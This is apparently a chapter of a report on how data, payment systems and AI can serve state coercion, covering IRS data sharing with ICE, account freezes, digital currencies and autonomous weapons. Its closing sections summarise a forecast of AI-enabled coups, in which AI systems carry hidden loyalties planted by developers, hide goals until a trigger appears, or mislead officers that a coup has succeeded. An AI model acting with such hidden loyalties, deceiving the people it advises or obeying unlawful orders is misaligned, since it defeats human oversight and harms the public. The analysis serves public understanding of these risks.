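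In November 2025 a federal judge sided with groups challenging the policy and blocked it. In February 2026 a panel of the appeals court in Washington refused to issue a similar block in a separate case. The judges wrote that the law lets the IRS disclose addresses for criminal investigations in response to a valid request, but they did not rule on whether the agreement was legal (FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*). That month an IRS official admitted that the agency had shared some data improperly, and a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using IRS data in enforcement.

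On 8 September 2026 another panel of the Washington court upheld the November block. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure handled millions of records "without any individual review". The two appeals rulings do not conflict, because the first concerned what the IRS may do with a valid request and the second found that ICE's requests were probably not valid. ICE may still make lawful requests about individuals.

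The government argued that the block hampered law enforcement and caused harm by making the IRS notify a court before disclosures. After the ruling, the Department of Homeland Security said it would use "all available legal tools" to find and deport immigrants with final removal orders. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency also appears to have been involved in the data sharing, and in August a court ordered it to disclose its internal communications about the deal, according to The New Republic's *Judge Rules Trump's Defense of IRS-ICE Agreement Is “Weak Sauce”*.

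The US health department also gave ICE access in 2025 to records of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A judge blocked this in August for the twenty states that had sued, but in December he allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses. People can refuse to give data to the immigration authorities, but they may have to give it to the tax office or a hospital.

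### False alarms and guarded messages

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are organising protests, and a model flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

A second, equally accurate test of the flagged people would leave 810 organisers and about 1,000 others. These figures hold only if the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, and two models that read the same messages will probably flag the same jokes by mistake. Such errors may not bother a ruler who mainly wants to frighten people, but they will matter more to police who have to follow or question everyone on the list.

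False alarms matter much less when officials already know who they want. The Golden Shield's ticket alerts start from a list of petitioners, and the officials in Zhengzhou were looking for customers of four banks, so the software only had to recognise people someone had already chosen. Data makes control cheapest in cases like these. It is much less clear that a government can find unknown opponents by reading what everybody writes.

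Rulers can also misread accurate records. People who expect the police to read their messages write more carefully, so the messages reveal less about public opinion even as reading them becomes cheaper. Local officials often have reasons to report that all is calm, and a model's summary of their reports will include the same claim. A government that is good at catching known critics may therefore still be surprised by a protest.

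### Limits on data use

Tax offices, hospitals and police often need the same kinds of records and software. Linking databases can expose a false benefit claim, and contact tracing can slow an epidemic, so a ban on all linking would prevent valuable uses. Purpose limits instead let an institution use data only for the reason it collected them or for exceptions named in law.

The US tax law shows both the value and the weakness of such limits. It set clear conditions, and groups outside the government could ask independent judges to enforce them. But by the time the first judge acted, ICE already had the 47,289 records. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the appeals judges' view that unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy". Officials in Zhengzhou also broke a purpose limit, but the depositors had to rely on the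 same government to punish those officials.

Keeping databases separate means an official who wants to combine them needs help from more people, any of whom may refuse or talk to a journalist. Separation offers little protection if one government controls both databases and they use the same identity number, because anyone with a copy of each can join them quickly. Deletion is more reliable. The Chinese city of Wuxi announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion records from its COVID controls. If no copies remain, later officials can't misuse those records.

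The law can also restore some of the work that computers removed, by requiring a person to check each request. If an ICE employee had spent ten minutes on each of the 1.28 million requests, the checks would have kept more than a hundred people busy full time for a year. A large agency could spare the staff to check requests about people it seriously suspected of crimes, but it would have had a reason to leave most of the others off the list.

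## How can payment systems and digital currencies be used to coerce people?

A card payment leaves a record of where the person was when they paid, which a government can add to whatever else it knows about them. The payment also needs approval from several firms, any of which can refuse it. An official who can get the payment refused can stop the person from buying food or a train ticket home.

### One purchase in four kinds of money

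If a woman buys a coat with 80 euros in cash, only she and the shopkeeper need to know. Nobody can block the payment from a distance, and she gets her money back only if the shop agrees or a court orders a refund. Governments can still limit cash withdrawals or cancel banknotes, as India did in November 2016 with notes that made up 86 percent of its currency by value.

If a woman buys a coat by card, the shop's terminal sends a request to the shop's bank, which passes it through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued her card. That bank checks her balance, its software estimates the risk of fraud, and the shop gets an answer within seconds. The banks settle the money between them later. All these firms see the amount, the time and the name of the shop, though usually not what she bought. Any of them can refuse the payment. Her bank can also reverse it later through a chargeback, for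 example if the coat never arrives.

To pay with a stablecoin, a person uses a secret key to sign a transfer and sends it to a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. Anyone can look up the amount and the two addresses. The record doesn't include the payer's name, but the exchange that sold them the tokens usually knows which address is theirs. Before the computers record the transfer, they run the token's program, which contains the issuer's list of blocked addresses. If the payer's address is on the list, the transfer fails, even though nobody else has their key. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and issue new ones to someone else.

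With a retail central bank digital currency (CBDC), a shopper's bank or payment app would typically check her identity and pass her payment instruction to a ledger that the central bank runs. Some designs also allow offline payments, which move value directly from a chip in her phone to one in the shop's terminal. No outsider can see or refuse an offline payment while it is happening.

| Money | Who sees the payment | Who can block it | Who can reverse it | Who can attach conditions |
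|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Buyer and seller | Nobody from a distance | The seller, or a court | The state, by cancelling notes |
| Bank card | Both banks, the network and the shop | Any of them | The buyer's bank | The buyer's bank, for example by type of shop |
| Stablecoin | Anyone, but without names | The issuer | The issuer, in effect | The issuer, in the token's program |
| Retail CBDC, online | The payment provider, and the central bank if the design lets it | The provider or the central bank | Depends on the rules | The central bank, unless law or design prevents it |

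### Conditions the user can't remove

Programmable money carries conditions that its holder can't remove, unlike a scheduled rent payment, which a tenant can cancel. In October 2020, the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 residents 200 yuan each in e-CNY, China's digital currency. They had about a week to spend it in 3,389 shops in one district, and then lost whatever was left. The money was a gift, so the conditions left nobody worse off. But if salaries expired after a week, people couldn't save money to live on while striking or protesting.

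An expiry date takes money away from its owner, while a freeze only stops her from moving it. With a blacklist, the system automatically freezes or refuses payments for everyone listed. Spending limits cap how much a person can pay, or exclude certain shops or goods. Offline use offers some protection against blacklists, because a phone without a connection can't check the latest one, but it doesn't protect against a cap or expiry date that the manufacturer has built into the chip.

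Governments can restrict spending without a digital currency. Between 2016 and 2023, Australia paid welfare recipients in several regions most of their benefits, usually 80 percent, on a Cashless Debit Card. The card ran on ordinary card technology but couldn't be used to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. A new government abolished it after critics argued that it humiliated people without clearly helping them.

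### WikiLeaks, Ottawa and Moscow

WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables in November 2010. Within three weeks PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America had stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered this, and in January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to impose sanctions on WikiLeaks. PayPal cited a State Department letter that described the group's activities as illegal.

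WikiLeaks estimated that the blockade cost it 95 percent of its revenue, and it suspended publishing in October 2011 to raise money. It later resumed publishing with help from bitcoin donations and a French charity that collected card payments for it. In April 2013, Iceland's supreme court ordered Valitor, a local card processor, to reopen a donation channel. WikiLeaks won because Valitor had broken its contract with the firm that collected the donations, so the ruling did not establish a general right to receive payments.

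In February 2022, truckers and others who opposed COVID rules blocked the centre of Ottawa and several border crossings. Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act on 14 February and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of anyone taking part. The banks needed no court order, and customers could not sue them for complying in good faith. The banks froze about 280 accounts, which held roughly C$8 million, and reopened most of them within about a week.

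The freezes came with a demand that protesters could meet by going home. Some probably did, but police cleared Ottawa during the same days, so it's hard to tell how much the freezes contributed to ending the protest. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had been justified in declaring an emergency, but faulted the lack of a clear way to get an account unfrozen. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that declaring the emergency had not been justified and that the freezing order had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. An appeals court upheld his decision in January 2026, almost four years after the accounts had reopened.

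Russia had prepared to be cut off from foreign card networks. After Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in 2014 because of US sanctions, the government created a national system for processing domestic card payments and a card called Mir. Visa and Mastercard had to route their domestic Russian transactions through this system. When they left Russia in March 2022, Visa and Mastercard cards issued there stopped working abroad and in foreign online shops, but still worked inside the country. Russians had fewer alternatives for foreign payments, and several Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir that September after the US Treasury warned foreign banks about it.

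Russian households therefore lost much less than WikiLeaks did. The national system also gave the Russian government more control over its citizens' payments, and the government was already willing to use banks against opponents. In 2019 it froze accounts linked to the anti-corruption foundation of Alexei Navalny, the country's best-known opposition politician.

### The judges' cards and bank accounts

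US sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court affected more than their accounts in the United States. Kimberly Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou sued the US government in June 2026, and Justice Initiative's *Memorandum of law in support for preliminary injunction* (2026) describes their losses. Prost's account at HSBC in New York is frozen. Bossa lost access to savings she had kept since 2003 at a credit union for United Nations staff. Alapini-Gansou can't use the card from her French bank. Prost and Alapini-Gansou also say their health insurers refuse to pay their claims, although Prost has paid her dues.

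US firms may not serve a sanctioned person, so a European bank's card can stop working if it runs on an American network. According to the filing, Prost also can't make simple transfers between European accounts to pay her bills. Such transfers don't need an American card network, so a more likely reason is that European banks fear for their American business. Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, a Peruvian judge, called it "over-compliance" when her Dutch bank cancelled her credit card, The Jerusalem Post reports.

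The US government sanctioned 17 people associated with the International Criminal Court before it sanctioned the court itself in October 2026, according to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). The Slovenian judge Beti Hohler told members of the European Parliament that she lost all her credit cards immediately after she was sanctioned, according to *Life under sanctions*. Prosecutor Karim Khan's bank accounts were closed and he lost his court email, Newsday reports.

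On 23 November 2026, Judge Jesse Furman in New York refused to suspend the sanctions on the three ICC judges. He dismissed Prost and Bossa's claim that the government had frozen their New York accounts without due process, and allowed only the claim that Secretary of State Marco Rubio chose to sanction the judges arbitrarily. Furman cited the "broad authority" that Congress had given the president and the deference that courts owe him on national security (Fredly, 2026, *Judge Refuses To Block Trump’s Sanctions On ICC Judges Who Targeted US*).

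Furman wrote that the sanctions broke with American traditions but that he was "not free to second-guess" them, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*. In a separate ruling that day, he found that the constitutional right to free speech protects people who submit evidence to the International Criminal Court from penalties under the sanctions order. Americans could therefore regain the right to submit evidence, but the sanctioned judges still can't use a credit card.

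### Seven billion frozen dollars

Stablecoin issuers can freeze money faster than any bank, even though stablecoins might look like a way around the banks. On 29 October 2026, hackers whom the FBI has linked to North Korea attacked Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion of the stolen tokens within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. Tether and its competitor Circle together froze about $2.3 billion within hours. Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that not all the wallets belonged to hackers. Stolen tokens can pass to someone who knows nothing about the theft.

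Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total, worth about $7 billion, and attributes most of that to fraud and theft. It says it has returned about 1.2 billion USDT to victims and law enforcement. To return funds, the company destroys the frozen tokens and issues replacements.

Owners rarely get a freeze lifted. Tether has removed only 3.6 percent of the addresses it ever blacklisted, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by a law firm that works on such cases. The guide counts 4,858 addresses blacklisted in twelve months. The low removal rate doesn't show whether the other freezes were correct, because thieves have good reason not to complain and small holders may be unable to afford a lawyer.

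Tether also follows the US Treasury's sanctions list. In April 2026 it froze more than $344 million at two addresses after receiving information from US authorities. A day later, those authorities publicly tied the addresses to Iran's central bank. The sanctioned judges are on the same list as the bank, so Tether would probably freeze their USDT too if it knew their addresses.

Circle has been more reluctant to act on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that after hackers robbed the trading platform Drift in 2026 and converted the proceeds into Circle's token, USDC, customers blamed Circle for not freezing the tokens. Circle says its policy is to freeze tokens when the law requires it. Waiting for an order protects innocent holders better, but it can also give a thief time to escape. The discretion to freeze tokens that helped the victims of the Binance hack would worry a political dissident.

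The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, requires any issuer that wants a US licence to be technically able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, and to obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze or destroy tokens. Such an order can come from a court or a federal agency, so an agency can have tokens frozen without asking a judge first if some other law gives it the power. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and people must be able to challenge it through whatever review the law provides. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027.

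### Digital money in China, Europe and the United States

China has the most experience with a retail digital currency. Its central bank designed the currency, called e-CNY, and distributes it through commercial banks. By November 2025, people had opened about 230 million personal wallets. The most basic kind requires only a phone number, but it can hold no more than 10,000 yuan and pay out no more than 5,000 a day. Higher limits require identification. The central bank calls this "controllable anonymity". A shop may not learn who a customer is, but phone companies in China register their customers' identities, so the authorities can usually find out.

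Since January 2026, banks have paid interest on the e-CNY in verified wallets and treated it as their own liability, much like a deposit. This money no longer quite fits the usual definition of a CBDC as a direct claim on the central bank, but the state can still see or freeze it.

China's central bank has said since 2021 that its digital currency, e-CNY, can run programs that attach conditions to payments. One use protects customers who pay a gym or tutor in advance by releasing the fee only as they receive their lessons. Most documented conditions apply to such prepayments and to vouchers like Shenzhen's. The technology would also allow punitive conditions, and China has no independent constitutional court that could stop the government from imposing them.

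The digital euro doesn't exist yet. The European Parliament's economic committee backed it in June 2026, and Reuters' *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) describes it as a way to make the euro zone less reliant on American credit cards. The full Parliament approved it in July by 416 votes to 169, according to Daily Sabah's *Digital Euro*, an opinion article that supports the project. Parliament then began negotiating the final law with EU governments, aiming for a deal by the end of 2026. The European Central Bank plans a pilot in 2027 and says it could issue the currency to the public in 2029 at the earliest.

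The European Commission's 2023 draft law states that the digital euro "shall not be programmable money", which it defines as money with built-in logic that makes some units less interchangeable than others. The draft still allows conditional payments that both payer and payee have agreed to, such as an automatic payment when a parcel arrives.

European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Parliament's version would also limit how much one person can hold, allow personal data to be processed only as far as the system needs it, and require most businesses to accept the currency. In the Commission's draft, the user's bank sees her online payments, while the ECB should not be able to tell who she is. If she pays offline, the bank sees only that she has loaded money onto the device or taken it off. This protects offline users better, because a later government could change who may read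 existing records, but there would be no record of their offline payments to read.

The United States has chosen private digital dollars. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to establish, issue or promote a CBDC, citing privacy risks among his reasons. A housing law that took effect on 11 July 2026 bars the Federal Reserve from issuing a retail CBDC until the end of 2030, according to Mondaq's *21st Century ROAD To Housing Act Becomes Law*. A later president could revoke the order, but only Congress can repeal the law. Neither prevents the government from freezing bank accounts or ordering a stablecoin issuer to destroy tokens.

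| | What the law forbids | What the technology permits |
|---|---|---|
| e-CNY | No specific ban on programmable money | Expiry dates, limits on shops, freezes |
| Digital euro (draft) | Programmable money; identification of users by the ECB | Online, much the same as e-CNY if a later law allowed it |
| United States | A retail CBDC until the end of 2030 | Freezing and destroying private stablecoins, which the law requires issuers to be able to do |

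### Would a public currency give the state a new switch?

Critics of central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) fear that a government could switch off a person's ability to spend. They often cite Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. He said in 2020 that a central bank would have "absolute control" over the rules for using a CBDC, and the technology to enforce them. He was describing what such a system could do, though critics often quote the remark as if it showed that central banks plan to use the system against people.

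The critics' stronger argument is that if most people used one ledger, one office could apply a new rule to everyone the same day. Today a government that wants to stop someone's spending has to enlist banks, card networks and perhaps a stablecoin issuer, and some of them may delay or go to court. A legal ban on programmable money protects people only until parliament changes it, and parliaments have granted sweeping powers in emergencies. Canada's government ordered the account freezes one day after declaring an emergency.

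Supporters answer that private payment systems already make nearly all of these powers possible. Without any CBDC, banks froze the Canadian accounts, Australia restricted spending with ordinary cards, and the judges lost their cards because of American sanctions. The ECB calculated that foreign card schemes handled 61 percent of card payments in the euro area in 2022, and that 13 of the 20 countries then using the euro had no national card scheme. The European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026) describes the new currency as a private and secure way to pay that would reduce this reliance on foreign providers.

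Both sides of the debate over a digital euro are partly right, because they worry about different governments. A digital euro would reduce Washington's power over European payments and somewhat increase that of European authorities, which Europeans can hold to account through elections and courts. The size of that increase would depend mostly on whether cash and private payments remained available. If people can hold only a few thousand digital euros, as the ECB has considered, most of their money will stay in banks, where a government can already have it frozen.

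A digital euro would not automatically restore access to payments for the judges under US sanctions. The European Commission's draft law requires payment providers to check their users against the EU's sanctions lists, which don't include the judges, and requires banks to offer basic digital euro services to customers who ask. But people would still get the currency through banks and similar firms. A bank that refuses a simple European transfer because it fears the US Treasury might refuse a digital euro transfer for the same reason. The duty to provide the service would help the judges only if a regulator enforced it against such banks.

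### When AI approves the payment or makes it

Banks have used software to detect fraud for decades, and AI lets them check more of each customer's behaviour in the moment before a payment goes through. Mastercard says one of its systems scores a purchase in under 50 milliseconds. If software checks 10 million payments a day and wrongly blocks one in 2,000, it will stop 5,000 legitimate payments a day. Most customers can confirm the purchase on their phone and try again, but if the bank blocks someone's whole account, that person may not be able to pay the rent.

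These errors are hard to challenge because banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities and are often forbidden to tell the customer. A bank loses little by dropping one customer but risks a large fine for keeping the wrong one, so it has reason to act on weak suspicions. Software makes it easy to do this to millions of people. No official has to order it, and the effect is similar to that of the European banks' over-compliance with US sanctions.

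AI agents add another firm that can refuse a purchase. A user might ask an agent to buy running shoes for under 100 euros. The agent picks a shop and sends it a payment credential, which the card network may have limited to a certain amount or seller. Visa and Mastercard both announced systems for these purchases in April 2025. OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT that September, using a protocol developed with the payment company Stripe, and Google announced its own protocol the same month.

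A spending limit that a user sets herself protects her from her AI agent's mistakes. The firms that supply the agent and the payment credential could use the same mechanism to exclude a seller or a kind of product. The agent can also leave a shop out of its search results, so the user never sees a refusal. Shops have some leverage too, because they can refuse to deal with agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for users.

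So far these are mostly disputes between companies over customers. A developer could use shopping agents to punish people only if those people depended on the agents, and today they can use the shop's website instead. If shops began to sell only through agents, or people forgot how to manage without them, the few firms that run the agents would gain much more leverage.

### Judges, offline money and spare networks

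If each freeze had required a court order, an independent judge would have reviewed the Canadian protesters' cases before they lost access to their money. Courts can act quickly, as an Ontario court did during the same protests when the provincial government applied for an order to freeze donations that supporters had collected on the website GiveSendGo. But no court could have acted within the 30 minutes that Tether needed after the Binance hack.

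A short freeze that ends unless a judge extends it would allow for both cases. British law has a similar rule. When a bank reports a suspicious transfer and asks for consent to make it, the National Crime Agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the transfer for another 31 days, after which only a court can extend the block. But a month without money is a long time for a family with no savings, so a freeze should leave enough for food, rent and a lawyer.

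A judge can only apply existing law, and Furman left the sanctions on the three judges in place because he read that law as giving the president very broad powers. Prost worked in a different kind of review from 2010 to 2015, when she was the first ombudsperson for the United Nations' Al-Qaida sanctions list and examined requests for removal. Since 2011, a person comes off that list if the ombudsperson recommends it, unless the states on the sanctions committee all agree to overrule the recommendation or send the matter to the Security Council. This puts the burden on those who want to keep the sanctions. People on the American list can ask the Treasury to remove them, but the government that sanctioned them makes the decision.

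The simplest safeguard against banks closing accounts on their own initiative is to require notice. For contracts made since April 2026, British banks must generally give customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before ending the contract. The rule has exceptions for suspected serious crime, so it helps least when software has flagged a customer for possible money laundering.

Digital money stored on an offline device can delay the effect of an account freeze. If a person has 500 euros on the device and spends 50 euros a day, she could keep spending for ten days after her account is frozen, or longer if others could pay her offline. A higher limit on offline holdings would protect her for longer, but losing the device would cost her more, and criminals could move more money unseen. Regulators could base the limit on how long a court normally takes to hear an urgent appeal.

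A parallel payment network protects a whole population if it is running before the cut-off, as Russia's was. Europe has begun building one called Wero, a payment service owned by European banks that moves money directly between accounts without an American card network. Wero is still much less widely accepted than Visa or Mastercard, and it would not have protected the judges from their own banks.

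## Could AI-driven weapons replace the soldiers and police who might refuse orders?

A government can freeze a protester's bank account from an office, but to clear a crowded square it needs police or soldiers willing to do it. Their ability to refuse gives them leverage over a ruler, and an officer planning a coup depends on them just as much. If weapons could operate without police or soldiers, a much smaller group could use force against everyone else.

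### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

In the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig marched for political reform every Monday. According to Hertle's *„Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen“* (1999), the party leader Erich Honecker ordered regional officials on 8 October to stop any further "riots" before they began. For the march on 9 October, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret police and factory militiamen, and openly threatened to use weapons.

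More than 70,000 people marched anyway. At 6:35 p.m. the local police chief got the interior minister to agree that his forces would only protect themselves. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives a different account, in which the acting local party secretary couldn't reach Honecker by phone, so he used his own authority to revoke the order to act.

Hertle thinks the commanders lost the will to act because the crowd was so large, but some of their men had already refused orders. Half of the militiamen called up that day, a month before the Berlin Wall fell, stayed at home or changed sides, and only one battalion appeared at full strength.

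Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), looked for such refusals in 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. When a regime responded to a campaign with violence, defections more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success. Many campaigns succeeded without defections, which occurred in 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones.

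Nepstad (2016), in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, cites a much larger estimate from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, that defections make success 46 times more likely. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Soldiers may also abandon a ruler because he is already losing, which would make defections look more decisive than they are.

Peaceful protest does not reliably produce defections either. Stephan and Chenoweth expected it to, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) found that nonviolent campaigns make only certain kinds of large-scale loyalty shifts more likely.

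Rulers can already reduce the risk of refusal without AI by dividing their security forces into specialised units. According to a research summary in Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in a given year of a campaign in an average country falls from 76 percent with minimal division to 14 percent with moderate division.

### Fifty commanders or five

Suppose a plotter needs the obedience of n commanders, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1. The probability that all of them obey is

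0.9ⁿ

If each commander independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.5 percent with 50 commanders and 59 percent with five. A plotter who could replace 45 of the 50 with obedient machines would raise that chance more than a hundredfold without persuading anybody.

The example makes a coup look harder than it is, because a plotter rarely needs everyone. If the plan can survive up to five refusals among the 50 commanders, its chance of success rises from 0.5 percent to 62 percent. Commanders also don't decide independently. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and argues that a coup is a coordination game in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing.

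On this theory, the outcome of a coup depends more on what officers believe than on which side is stronger. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of the book, explains that plotters often seize the main radio station so they can claim that almost the whole military supports them and that resistance is minor. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Officers who believe the claim join the coup to avoid being on the losing side, and the claim becomes true as they do.

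A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose that half the time the coup looks likely to succeed and each commander refuses with probability 0.01, and the other half it looks doomed and each refuses with probability 0.19. The average probability of refusal is still 0.1. The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case, in which all the commanders believe the same rumour and make the same choice.

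| How the commanders decide | All 50 obey | All 5 obey |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5% | 59% |
| Partly on shared beliefs | 30% | 65% |
| All alike | 90% | 90% |

The more officers follow one another in obeying or refusing orders, the less it helps a plotter to need fewer of them. Machines improve the plotter's odds mainly because they are less likely to refuse. Copies of one AI model would also tend to make the same decision, so if the model accepts an unlawful order, a thousand drones running it will probably accept it too, but if it refuses, the plotter may lose them all.

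### How AI could remove the need for supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let one person or a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, the report notes, and this need spreads power through society. It identifies three ways advanced AI could end this dependence.

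Leaders could openly make AI workers loyal to themselves. A president might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Under threat of war, the military might deploy them before anyone has decided what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. Within an AI company, a chief executive could replace engineers with AI that follows any lawful instruction.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty. An executive might tell obedient AI engineers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. An army could then buy weapons that pass every test but obey someone outside the chain of command.

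A few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. They could use it to take over an army's autonomous weapons or secretly build their own. Rising costs could leave only a few AI developers, and a developer that uses its AI to speed up its own research could gain a long lead. Developers would also have safety reasons to keep dangerous abilities from the public, and even from most of their own staff.

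| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Replace soldiers, officials or engineers, including in physical work | Institutions deploy it widely and let one person's orders come first |
| Hidden loyalty | Do most AI research itself, and hide its aims from auditors | An army or government buys the affected systems |
| Exclusive access | Surpass top human experts at tasks such as hacking or weapons design | A small group keeps this ability from its rivals |

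These routes can reinforce one another, since a leader with the best AI could use it to plant hidden loyalties that weaker AI can't detect. AI could also help with an ordinary coup. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a plotter who controlled it could have it tell them all at the same moment that the coup had already succeeded. The adviser would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio station, but it would give each officer a separate argument.

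All of this is a forecast. Forethought acknowledges that every route needs AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025. It also says that an AI's open or hidden loyalties matter most if armies or governments come to depend on AI. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a trigger appears, but the report describes deception by today's models as basic and easy to discover.

Exclusive access has come closest to reality, through OpenAI's safety restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. But no country yet has an army of autonomous robots that could be hacked.

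### What drones in Ukraine still need people for

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* compares this with a similar operation in December 2024, when people steered the ground robots remotely. It also reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could independently find, select and attack targets.

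AI mostly takes over at the end of the flight, when Russian jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. A person picks the target on a screen and the software steers the drone towards it. The think tank's interviews with soldiers and manufacturers suggest that this raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, and the pilots need less skill. One of the modules costs $50 to $100. Of the roughly two million drones Ukraine made in 2024, the armed forces bought only 10,000 with AI features.

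With this guidance, the pilot can still refuse a target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. A commander also needs fewer pilots for each strike. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment and other sources told Business Insider in August 2026 that Ukraine hopes one person will eventually control several drones at once. A commander could then depend on far fewer people long before any weapon chooses its own targets.

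Some drones may already attack without an operator. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, headlined an October 2026 report "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". Activists say that drones have struck targets independently in a few conflict zones but that such drones are not yet widely used, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Outsiders often can't tell how involved a person was in a given attack.

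One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* does not expect operators to disappear in the short or medium term. A drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make a mistake and threaten friendly troops or civilians, so an operator should first guide it to the right area. People also launch the drones, charge and repair them, and decide what to attack.

Police work is harder to automate than a strike on a tank. Officers search homes, make arrests, guard prisoners and try to tell an organiser from a passer-by. Armed drones could empty a square by killing people in it, but a ruler who wants the city to go back to work the next morning also needs this kind of policing.

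### Twenty seconds for each target in Gaza

Software can make refusal less likely even when a person has to approve every attack. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that an Israeli military system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. They said they did this despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

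The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly warns against confusing such systems, which help people choose targets, with weapons that attack on their own.

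If the officers' account is accurate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An officer who sees only a name and a score also has little reason to object, whereas the militiamen in Leipzig knew they might have to attack their neighbours.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. They usually use the term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human approval once a person has activated them. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of a new instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

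The convention's members met in Geneva that November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention decides by consensus, so a few objectors could block a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Guardian reported that Russia had obstructed the talks, and that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol.

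The members agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument whose legal status is undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

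Even a binding protocol might not protect protesters. Since a 2001 amendment, the convention has covered civil wars but not riots and similar disturbances. Negotiators could give a new protocol a wider scope, but most of the debate has been about war. A government that wants to reassure its citizens would also need to limit police use of AI-driven weapons in national law.

### Mechanics, rival units and insurgents

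Robot armies would still need people to make parts, supply electricity and repair machines, and those people could refuse. Forethought replies that sufficiently advanced AI would do physical work too, citing a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1. Replacing these workers would take a large robot industry as well as advanced software. Until that industry exists, workers who refuse could make it hard for a usurper to stay in power. But some, such as technicians who charge batteries, may not know what the drones are for, and a refusal might come too late to stop a coup that is over in a night.

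The plotter's machines would also face the rest of the armed forces. But according to the report, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. Singh's theory supports this, since officers who think the coup has won have little reason to resist it. The theory also suggests that a coup could fail if one respected general announces that the army is resisting, because other officers may then expect the coup to collapse and join him. A few automated units would then have to win an actual battle.

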